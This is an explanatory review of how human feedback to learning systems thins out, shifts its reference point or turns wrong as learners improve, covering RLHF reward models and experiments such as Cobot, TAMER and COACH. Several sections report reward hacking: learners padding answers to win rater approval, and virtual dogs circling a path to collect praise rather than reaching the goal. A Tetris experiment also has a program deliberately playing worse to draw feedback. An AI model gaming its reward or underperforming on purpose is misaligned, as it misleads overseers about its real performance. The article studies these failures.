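# How human feedback degrades once the learner outperforms its teacher

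## Human feedback as a training signal and the ways it can degrade

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods that train machines on people's reactions to what the machines do. A programmer can rarely write a formula for how well a robot folds a towel or how useful a chatbot's advice is, but a person can often tell a good attempt from a bad one. The training algorithm uses that person's judgment in place of the formula. The *teacher* here is the person who gives the feedback, or a weaker model standing in for a person. The *learner* is the agent or model that trains on the feedback, and its *policy* is its current rule for choosing actions or outputs. A *rater* is someone a laboratory pays or asks to mark, compare or check a learner's outputs.

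Training on human feedback is safest while the teacher knows more than the learner. Successful training ends that advantage, and the feedback may then change in ways nobody planned.

### Forms of feedback

The most direct form of human feedback is reward and punishment while the learner acts. The teacher presses one button for good behavior and another for bad, and the learner repeats what earned the good one. A rater can instead label a finished piece of behavior as accurate or inaccurate, or give it a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the two because a label given later reaches the learner only indirectly.

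A teacher can also give a demonstration, doing the task for the learner to imitate. Or the teacher can improve the learner's imperfect attempt, for instance by pushing a robot's arm into the right position. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats this as a separate form of feedback, called correction. In a comparison, the teacher sees two or more outputs and picks the best. Researchers first used comparisons in 2011 to adjust a learner's policy directly, and by 2016 and 2017 they were using them to learn a reward.

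These forms of feedback require different abilities from the teacher. To demonstrate a task, the teacher must be able to do it well, and to correct the learner, the teacher must be able to improve on what the learner just did. Once the learner has overtaken the teacher, the teacher can give few useful demonstrations or corrections. Labels and comparisons require only judgment, and comparisons don't even require a fixed standard, which is a large part of their appeal for training language models.

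### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model trained on a large amount of text and train it further on answers that people wrote, so that it learns the basics of following instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers. In one example from the survey, a user asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and that answer won the comparison.

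From many such pairs the developers train a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings by giving each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the prediction. The comparison data therefore don't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. They also don't show why the user chose one. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the recorded label is the same whichever of these led the user to choose it.

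In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. It scores the learner's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the learner to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. People may never see most of the answers that shape the learner at this stage.

### Judging and doing

The recipe depends on people being able to recognize good work that they could not produce, or could produce only slowly. One reason to collect comparisons, according to Liu and colleagues, is that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a completed grid is trivial. Similarly, most people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it.

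But a Sudoku puzzle has one solution and a short list of rules. When a question has many correct answers, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) illustrates this with a dartboard: a bigger board is easier to hit, but tracing its exact edge can still be difficult. For example, anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure, such as a triangle and three dots in a row. It is much harder to decide whether two tangled diagrams of a thousand dots each show the same network.

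Open-ended work tends to be harder to check than a completed Sudoku grid. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes requests that many different responses could satisfy, each perhaps only in part, with no single test of success. For example, producing an acceptable business plan may be easier than telling a sound plan from one with a hidden flaw.

The teacher only has to judge the plans the learner submits, and can reject any that are unclear. This is a reasonable safeguard if the learner stays fixed, but training moves a learner toward whatever passes, so if some flawed plans pass, the learner will produce more of them. Having the teacher compare answers does not solve this problem. Picking the right answer from a set is no harder than checking answers one by one, since anyone who can check an answer can check each option. But this assumes that the set contains a right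 answer, and two chatbot replies may both be wrong.

### What "outperforming the teacher" can mean

Because judging and doing come apart, a learner can outperform its teacher in three senses that are easy to run together.

Feedback doesn't necessarily degrade just because the learner does the task better than its teacher. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but trailed them at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both models are long out of date, so the result is no guide to current abilities, but it does show that people can be competent judges of a model that outperforms them.

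The learner may produce work that the teacher cannot check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs scattered through it. This can happen even if the learner is not the better programmer, because a rater who could write every line of that code might not have the weeks it would take to read it. Leike adds that once a person or another model points to a suspected bug, deciding whether it is real is far easier than finding it was. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap" in uncheckable work, where people want AI to help because expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need that same judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable.

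A learner may also become better at predicting the teacher's approval than the teacher is at judging quality. If raters slightly prefer long answers, a learner that picks up this preference can gain approval by padding, even if it knows less about the subject than any of them. Liu and colleagues describe this with two functions, the true usefulness of an answer and the reward model's estimate of it. The estimate can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made but far off on the answers that training favors, because training selects for high estimates and some of those are high by mistake. Training also shifts the policy toward kinds of answer that were rare or absent in those comparisons. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward climbs while true performance stalls or falls, and it can happen without any superhuman ability.

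### Three ways the feedback degrades

As the learner improves, the teacher's feedback can thin out, change its reference point, or become wrong.

*Thinning* is a fall in how often the teacher gives feedback as training goes on. The teacher may find fewer faults to react to, or may get tired. The learner then has less feedback to learn from, and silence could mean either that the last action was fine or that nobody was watching.

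A rater comparing two outputs must pick a winner, so a rater who can't tell which is better has to guess. One version of the formula above, which Liu and colleagues also describe, multiplies the gap in scores by a number for the rater's reliability. When that number is zero, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen, but the resulting label looks the same in the dataset as a considered judgment. Even a careful rater's labels can become less informative. In the standard calculation, the information in one comparison shrinks with the square of the difference between the two outputs' features. If a learner's answers grow more alike as it improves, each new label can therefore add almost nothing.

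Some rating forms let raters decline to judge, though raters may not feel free to do so. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) let people who were checking facts choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip the question, but asked them to avoid doing either and scored "can't assess" answers as incorrect. Their AI rater was already more accurate on this task than the average person (87.7% against 75.1%).

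Feedback can also change in meaning while its rate stays the same. A piano teacher praises a beginner for getting through a scale, and six months later frowns when the same pupil plays it the same way. The playing is no worse, but an algorithm that treated praise and frowns as absolute scores would conclude that it was. The teacher is giving *policy-dependent feedback*, which rates an action against what the learner usually does. Both this shift and thinning can happen whenever the learner improves, even if it hasn't overtaken its teacher.

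Feedback is wrong when the teacher approves of the worse output, and the pattern of these mistakes matters more than their number. *Random error* is unrelated to any feature of the output, so it averages out. If three raters each judge a pair correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Systematic error* follows a feature of the output, such as its length or confident tone. If long answers mislead all three raters in the same cases, adding a hundred more raters with the same weakness will not help, and a reward model fitted to their choices will learn to score length. Recchia and colleagues point to two biases likely to cause systematic errors when people check AI: automation bias, which is assuming that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, which is favoring evidence for what one already believes.

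When raters must choose between two answers but can't tell which is better, their errors may be random or systematic. If they choose at random, more labels will reduce the noise. But they may well choose the answer that sounds more confident, and a learner can pick up that pattern.

### Where training still needs human judgment

Much training now avoids the problem by having a program, rather than a person, compute the reward. The program checks whether a math answer matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. Such a check is inexpensive, gives the same score every time and, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", as long as what it checks is the actual goal. People still have to write the tests, but in these areas a learner can surpass its teachers without anyone having to judge its work. Progress there has been quick. The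 measures on which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up are mostly in programming and mathematics.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this kind of training carries over to work that no program can check. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward.

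| Training prompts | Source of reward | Math test (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Math problems | Automatic answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Math problems | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The automatic check improved conversation, but its win rate was less than half of what chat prompts and a reward model achieved together. Replacing the check with the reward model on math prompts hardly helped, so the prompts had to be open-ended as well. A model trained with automatic checking on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, did not close the gap either, scoring 30.3%. A language model judged the conversations, so the last column measures which answers that judge favors. Longer answers don't fully explain the gap, because it remained on a second benchmark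 after a correction for length and formatting.

Liu and colleagues likewise treat automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, since the checks capture only a narrow notion of quality that leaves out things like tone, safety and helpfulness. Research planning also requires human judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own researchers had to score the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On that task, at least, the human judges were still more capable than the models.

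Developers can also use another model as the rater. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. But the AI judge has biases and overconfidence of its own, and many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

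## Experiments with people who train simple learners

Researchers can observe feedback change most directly by giving people a simple software agent to reward and punish, then recording how people respond as the agent improves. The agents in these experiments are chat-room characters, game robots and cartoon dogs, all far weaker than any current language model. But because these agents are so simple, a researcher can decide exactly what they do next and see how the teacher reacts.

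### A chat-room agent that drew less and less feedback

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users met in rooms to talk. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it with a typed command, and a hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined them according to who was in the room.

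Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the agent took 63,123 of these actions between May and October 2000 and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so about 5% of its actions drew any reaction. Of those users, 218 contributed 20 events or fewer. One user, "User M", contributed 594, and the policy Cobot learned for this user picked one kind of word game 99% of the time.

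An agent that is learning successfully should collect more reward over time, but Cobot's average reward fell. So did the total amount of feedback, both praise and punishment. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tastes change, and LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so a feature that excited them in May could irritate them by August. The second is that satisfied users give less feedback because they see no need to keep rewarding an agent that already behaves as they wish. As evidence for the second explanation, they report that User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, gave feedback less often over the months even though Cobot had learned what both of them liked.

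Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that average reward is a poor measure of success in such a setting. That seems right, but the evidence from the two users doesn't show why the feedback fell. User M had trained Cobot to favor one word game and may have got tired of it. The study had no comparison group, and nobody could rerun its five months in a live community.

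### A kitchen robot that drew more

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected to see the same decline but found the opposite. They asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants dragged a bar up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and could click on an object to attach the message to it. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake she could then bake alone. All but one of the participants succeeded.

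People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, by which time many people were giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was working. They also stopped giving feedback that didn't work. Many had tried attaching messages to particular objects early on, but gave this up, as the learning algorithm ignored which object a message was attached to. The Sophie and Cobot results are compatible, because Sophie's trainers had money at stake and a task with a clear end, while Cobot's had neither. But together they show that feedback doesn't always fall as training proceeds.

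The kitchen study also shows that a teacher who knows the task perfectly can still give misleading feedback. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on Sophie's last action. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, before any correct step had involved it. They seem to have meant "pick that up next". The algorithm counted these *anticipatory rewards* in favor of Sophie's previous action, whatever it was.

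People also praised far more than they punished, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most participants already mostly gave praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped punishing because it produced no visible reaction. Either way, frequent praise was not a reliable sign that the learner was doing well.

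### Two experiments with Tetris

If trainers give less feedback because they judge the learner good enough, then feedback should decline more among people who know they are teaching than among people who think they are only commenting. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* with students at the University of Texas at Austin. Each student watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key to reward a placement or another to punish it. The program used TAMER, an algorithm that predicts the trainer's immediate reaction to each possible move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

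The researchers told 27 students that the program was learning from them. They told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the program learned from these students too. Over 720 moves, the two groups gave feedback equally often and trained equally good players. In a Bayesian analysis, no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference on both measures. This is modest evidence against deliberate tapering. The researchers had told students to press a key when the program made a good or bad move, and students pressed so often that there may have been little room for a difference.

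In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether a program could win back its trainer's attention by misbehaving. They loosened the instructions, asking students to respond only when they felt it was necessary. One group of 19 students trained a program that always played the move it rated best. Another 30 trained a program that played worse moves whenever its trainer's recent feedback dropped off. A further 30 trained a program that misplayed just as much, but on a schedule copied from another student's session, so its bad moves were unrelated to what its own trainer was doing.

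The misbehavior did not significantly increase feedback, and both programs that misplayed ended up worse at Tetris than the one that didn't. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose programs had become reasonably good, since a deliberate blunder is hard to notice in a player that blunders anyway. In this subset, the 10 students whose program reacted to their silence gave more feedback than the 16 whose program always played its best, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1). The full sample doesn't support Knox and colleagues' claim that lower-quality play is a tool for increasing feedback, and a borderline result in a subset chosen after the fact is weak evidence for it. More feedback would not necessarily have helped either, because labels on deliberately bad moves may do little to teach a program to tell the best move from the second best.

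### Rewards as comments

Designers of reward-based learners usually assume that rewards are something for the learner to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked whether teachers think of rewards that way. In their task, a cartoon dog must follow a path around a garden to reach a house. The teacher responds to each step using a slider that runs from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

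In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single steps, each supposedly taken by a different dog. They praised steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. But for 36 of the 39, the ratings added up to a positive total for a dog that walked most of the way along the path and then cut back through the garden to the start. One lap earned +1.20 on average, so a dog trying to maximize its reward would keep repeating the loop and never go home. The ratings make more sense as comments, where praise means "that was the right step" and the teacher expects the learner to understand it that way.

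In their second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game "days". The researchers had programmed the dog's improvement in advance, so everyone saw the same steps. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the longer account by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports that participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its programmed ability, with a correlation of 0.95. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement correlated less closely, at 0.44, although the 2015 report gave 0.85 for the same experiment.

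As the dog got better, people praised its correct steps less. If praise only meant "correct", they would praise a correct step as much on the eighth day as on the third. Ho and colleagues thought some teachers were trying to "wean" the learner off rewards, and acknowledged that their model did not fully explain the decline. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. By the twelfth day, praise for steps along the path had dropped to an estimated 0.43, compared with 0.65 at the end of the shorter version, but it had not disappeared.

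These participants had to rate every step before continuing, so the experiment measured how strong their praise was, not how often they gave it. It is therefore not direct evidence of thinning, but it may suggest a cause, since a person who is free to stay silent will probably skip the weakest praise first.

A third set of experiments replaced the scripted dog with real learning algorithms, in three versions with 180 people each. One version presented the learner as a four-year-old boy who had to keep off the carpet. Some of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and people managed to teach them the whole task. Others, designed to maximize reward, learned to stay on the path but then tended to wander along it collecting praise instead of going into the house. The trainers did not reduce the praise that these learners were exploiting.

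This is reward hacking, and it happened on a nine-tile board with trainers who knew where the dog should go. People did worse at training algorithms that were better at maximizing reward. Algorithms that knew the layout and could plan ahead were generally harder to train than ones that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues point out that the easier ones did better only because they were worse at finding the loophole.

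### The same step after good and bad behavior

When teachers praise a learner less as it improves, this suggests that they compare each action with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones.

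The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The trainer then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as the trainer had been led to expect. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever it had done before. The researchers compared how trainers rated the first step of that run, which was the same for everyone.

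| Dog's behavior in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on what the dog had been doing and to punish it otherwise. A fixed standard would have produced roughly the same rating in every row. The ratings after bad behavior differed significantly from those in each other group, but the difference between the alright and good groups could be due to chance. The paper does not give the number of participants, and the ratings varied widely within each group.

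Fatigue can't explain this pattern. Every trainer had sat through two runs, and all of them had to rate every step, so nobody could respond less often. A tired trainer might leave the slider near the middle, but tiredness would not make one group reward a step that the others punished. The result doesn't show how much fatigue contributes to less frequent feedback in longer sessions, or whether people took their reference point from the dog's behavior or from the label they heard beforehand.

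MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q is how well things will go if the learner takes that action and then follows its current policy, and V is how well they will go on average if it just follows that policy. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about +4 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green tiles, and about −4 for one that nearly always takes the best route.

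The formula also predicts that praise will fade. If a dog takes the best route half the time and crosses the green the other half, its average is 6 and the best route earns +4. Once the dog takes the best route 90% of the time, its average is 9.2 and the same route earns only +0.8. At 100%, the route earns nothing. A teacher who gave feedback this way would stop giving it just as the learner mastered the task, even if they weren't tired or bored.

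The fit is not exact. A dog that had taken the detour all along had got neither better nor worse, so its rating should have been near zero, but it was −18.3. Perhaps those trainers compared the dog with what they hoped to see by then, since they had already rated the detour in two runs and the dog took it again anyway. The experiment shows that the reference point changes with the learner's performance, but not that it always equals the learner's average.

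### Why trainers give less feedback

Cobot's users may have been bored or satisfied, and trainers elsewhere may have been tired or deliberately giving less feedback. These experiments don't isolate any of these four explanations, but some fit the evidence better than others.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation but has little direct support, mainly because none of these researchers measured it. In Ho's longer experiment, trainers praised less after eleven days but still reacted to mistakes, which counts against fatigue. When the dog walked the loop through the garden on the twelfth day, ratings for the whole lap averaged close to zero. Ratings for the three steps on the path were still positive, so the other three steps must have drawn almost as much punishment in total.

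Boredom explains a drop in rewards better for Cobot than for the other learners. Cobot's job was to amuse people, so users had a real reason to stop rewarding a joke once they tired of it. But a dog that takes the correct path is still correct, even if it is dull to watch.

If trainers give less feedback because they are satisfied, they should give more when the learner gets worse. The Tetris program that played worse when trainers stopped giving feedback came close to testing this. It produced at most a marginal rise in feedback among successful trainers, but many of the programs never played well enough to satisfy anyone, so it was not a clean test.

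Trainers may taper their feedback deliberately. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) report that some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal. Silence implies approval from a trainer who only punishes and disapproval from one who only rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that tapering is also useful because it saves the trainer effort and lets training run into ordinary use without a formal end. But the students who knew they were teaching a Tetris program gave feedback just as often as those who thought they were critiquing a recording. If tapering were mainly a teaching strategy, those who knew they were teaching should have tapered more.

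Satisfaction and policy-dependent feedback together account for most of what these trainers did, although the case for satisfaction rests heavily on two LambdaMOO users.

### The trainers still knew the right answer

These experiments are seriously limited as evidence about learners that outperform their teachers, because the teachers were able to judge what the learner did. The trainers could all see the path to the house and knew how to bake the cake, and Cobot's users judged it against their own tastes, which they knew best. The results show how feedback changes as a learner becomes competent, but not how it fails when the learner goes beyond what the teacher can judge.

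None of these papers reports a learner that outperformed its trainer. If it happened unnoticed, it was most likely in the Tetris study. Late in the second experiment, 47 of the 79 programs were clearing more than 100 lines a game, which may well be more than some of the students training them could clear. Knox and colleagues scored only the programs' games, so we can't tell whether any program outplayed its trainer. Even if some did, a student who could not clear 100 lines could still see whether a piece had left a hole.

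## Learning algorithms tested on feedback that thins out or shifts

When trainers praise a learner less as it improves, the change may do no harm or may undo what they have taught, depending on how the learning algorithm interprets feedback.

### Three interpretations of the same feedback

An algorithm can treat feedback as a reward to maximize. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the total reward an action will bring, immediately and over all later steps, and favors the action with the highest total. The dogs that wandered along the path collecting praise also learned by maximizing reward.

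TAMER, the algorithm from the Tetris experiments, picks the action that it predicts the trainer will rate highest. It treats each response as a sample of a fixed score for the action and moves its prediction toward that response. It ignores later rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences, so the learner has no incentive to walk in circles for praise. But TAMER also assumes that a correct move will draw the same response at the end of training as at the start.

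MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for policy-dependent feedback. COACH keeps no score for each action. It makes the action the learner just took more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, α is the step size and f is the feedback. π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change to θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying common actions more often than rare ones.

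| Trainer's response to an action | Reward maximizer | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker praise than before | Lowers its estimate of the action | Lowers the action's score | Makes the action more likely, by a smaller step |
| Silence | May count it as zero, so the estimate drifts toward zero | No change | No change |
| Punishment after earlier praise | Lowers its estimate | Lowers the score, which still reflects the old praise | Makes the action less likely |

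The entry for TAMER and silence applies to the original version, which skips any step without feedback, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. Less frequent feedback only slows learning for that version and for COACH, but the two respond differently to weaker praise.

### Why praise fades and changes sign

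COACH assumes that people's feedback resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much an action improves on the learner's usual behavior. Suppose a learner has three possible actions, worth 1, 2 and 3. The feedback for each one then depends on the learner's habit:

| Learner's habitual action | V | Feedback for action 1 | Feedback for action 2 | Feedback for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
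| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Action 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Action 3 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A trainer gives action 2 a score of +1 when the learner habitually takes action 1, because action 2 is an improvement. Once the learner habitually takes action 3, the trainer gives action 2 a score of −1, because it is now worse than what the learner usually does. The trainer's opinion of action 2 hasn't changed.

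The zeros along the diagonal are the other effect. If the learner takes an action with probability p, and the alternatives it takes the rest of the time are worth m on average, then V = pQ + (1 − p)m, and so

A = (1 − p)(Q − m)

As p approaches 1, the feedback approaches zero, no matter how good the action is. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to give feedback this way, rewarding an imperfect action while it is progress and withdrawing the reward later.

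The formula also implies that feedback averages zero over the actions the learner takes, whether the learner is a novice or an expert. If Cobot's users were giving feedback of this kind, no one could have told from their average reward whether Cobot was getting better.

### A robot that unlearned a behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a task in which weaker praise makes TAMER forget what it has learned. The learner was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, and it chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It was supposed to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and drive forward when only a cylinder was.

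The trainer first showed the robot the ball and gave many rapid rewards for staying, which TAMER added up into a large signal. The trainer then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward.

Suppose earlier training gave staying a score of 5 and driving forward a score of 3, and a single press counts as 1. TAMER treats the press as evidence that staying is worth 1, so it lowers the score from 5 toward 1. Once the score falls below 3, driving forward becomes the higher-scoring option. COACH doesn't have this problem because it doesn't compare the new reward with earlier ones. Any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

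The same trainer also taught the robot five behaviors with each algorithm. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and often needed the trainer to repeat feedback for things it had already learned. This was not a controlled comparison. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately used fading praise, which suits COACH. One of the two behaviors TAMER failed to learn involved rewarding a long sequence of past actions at once, which TAMER does not support. The demonstration shows that fading praise can erase a behavior, but not how often this would happen with ordinary trainers.

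### What COACH converges to

COACH is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's average feedback satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in a given situation. The advantage is the case in which v(s) equals the learner's average. A trainer who is equally generous about every action does no harm on average, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 100% and COACH cannot raise them all at once.

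In the virtual-dog experiment, people punished a dog for taking the same detour it had always taken, although the advantage formula predicts a rating near zero for that choice. COACH could still learn from such trainers, as long as their disappointment lowered their ratings of every possible step by the same amount. They would also need a fair idea of the learner's current policy, which they can only estimate by watching the learner.

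Under this condition, errors in the trainer's Q can lower the learner's performance. Suppose the trainer mistakenly believes that action 2 is worth 3 and action 3 is worth 2. A learner that already takes action 3, the best one, will earn +1 whenever it tries action 2. It will switch, and from then on action 3 will earn −1. COACH has converged as promised, but to the policy that is best by the trainer's values, and true performance has fallen from 3 to 2. The feedback then fades to zero, just as it would after successful training, so neither the trainer nor the learner gets any sign that something went wrong.

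Shah and colleagues make this dependence explicit in a proof about a modified algorithm, E-COACH. When a trainer marks actions as right or wrong, the best policy under the feedback is the one the trainer has in mind. The learner's loss on the real task shrinks to zero as it approaches that policy, but only if every policy that is best under the feedback is also best at the task. That assumption is doubtful once the learner has surpassed its trainer.

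Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy even if the trainer's feedback is correct. It gives updates late in a run as much weight as early ones, so it acts as if distant rewards mattered as much as immediate ones. In their example, going left earns a reward of about 4 immediately and 14 in the long run, while going right earns about 10 immediately. A learner meant to give future rewards little weight should go right, but COACH goes left. E-COACH fixes this by giving later updates less weight.

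Shah and colleagues then ran E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated trainers. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with immediate rewards, right-or-wrong marks and advantage feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had trouble with advantage feedback, although they note that it had handled advantage feedback in other experiments. Q-learning's success with advantage feedback is surprising, because this feedback always averages zero and so gives a reward maximizer nothing to accumulate, and they have no proof that Q-learning will succeed elsewhere. The case for COACH's interpretation of feedback therefore rests more on its mathematics than on clear experimental evidence that it outperforms the alternatives.

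Later work still assumes that the reference point moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH and likewise treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) instead converts people's real-time scores into comparisons between moments that are close together. A trainer's standard is unlikely to move much within a few seconds, so it should largely cancel out of the comparison. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, which can keep training the learner after people stop giving feedback. This helps when feedback thins out, but the reward model reflects only the judgments people have already made.

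### What silence means

COACH changes nothing when the trainer is silent, but silence can contain information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) sorted trainers by when they responded. They classed 125 as reward-focused. These trainers usually responded to correct actions but not to incorrect ones, so their silence usually followed a mistake. Another 93 usually responded to both, 6 mainly punished mistakes, and 3 rarely responded.

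Their algorithm, SABL, treats each response as evidence about which behavior the trainer wants. In one simulation, a reward-focused trainer stayed silent after 10% of the actions she judged correct and 90% of those she judged incorrect, and misjudged 5% of actions. Silence therefore followed 14% of the actions that were truly correct and 86% of the incorrect ones, which makes it about six-to-one evidence of a mistake. The simulated trainer was teaching one of 192 possible behaviors on a grid, and Loftin and colleagues counted how many steps the learner needed to identify it:

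| Simulated trainer | Learner knows what silence means | Learner infers it | Learner treats silence as uninformative | Learner has it backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mainly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Learning took at least twice as long when the algorithm ignored the trainer's silence, and usually failed when it interpreted silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant. I-SABL, the version that infers the meaning of silence from the trainer's past feedback, did nearly as well with the reward-focused trainer as the version that was given the meaning in advance.

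Results were similar when people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that averaged rewards and skipped silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero. In a second study, with only amateur dog trainers, I-SABL reached 50% and SABL 23%. SABL's drop between the studies shows how much such figures depend on who is training.

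Both SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's silence has the same meaning throughout training, but its meaning can change when feedback depends on the learner's policy. A reward-focused trainer may be silent early on because the action was wrong, and later because the learner has mastered it. With the settings above, one reward is 19-to-1 evidence that an action is right, but two silences are about 38-to-1 evidence that it is wrong. If a trainer praised an action once and then took it for granted, the learner would soon conclude that the action was wrong.

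Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, found by contrast that their program learned best when it counted silence as approval. They asked 26 people to watch recorded games of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. People stayed silent about 30% of the time. A Q-learning program then learned the game from its score, using these ratings to adjust how likely it was to try each move. Counting silence as approval worked best even with ratings from people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

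People may tend to approve silently, but Cederborg and colleagues found another possible reason. The recorded moves were better than random, so most of the moves that received no feedback were decent. For the same reason, marking every recorded move "good" also worked significantly better than marking every one "bad".

Differences in the learners' skill probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Loftin's learners started out knowing nothing, while the Pac-Man recordings showed the experimenters playing. With the simulation's reward-focused trainer, only about 5% of the moves that meet with silence are correct when the learner picks at random among four actions, but about 59% are correct when the learner is right 90% of the time. So even if a trainer's habits stay the same, approval becomes the better interpretation of silence as the learner improves.

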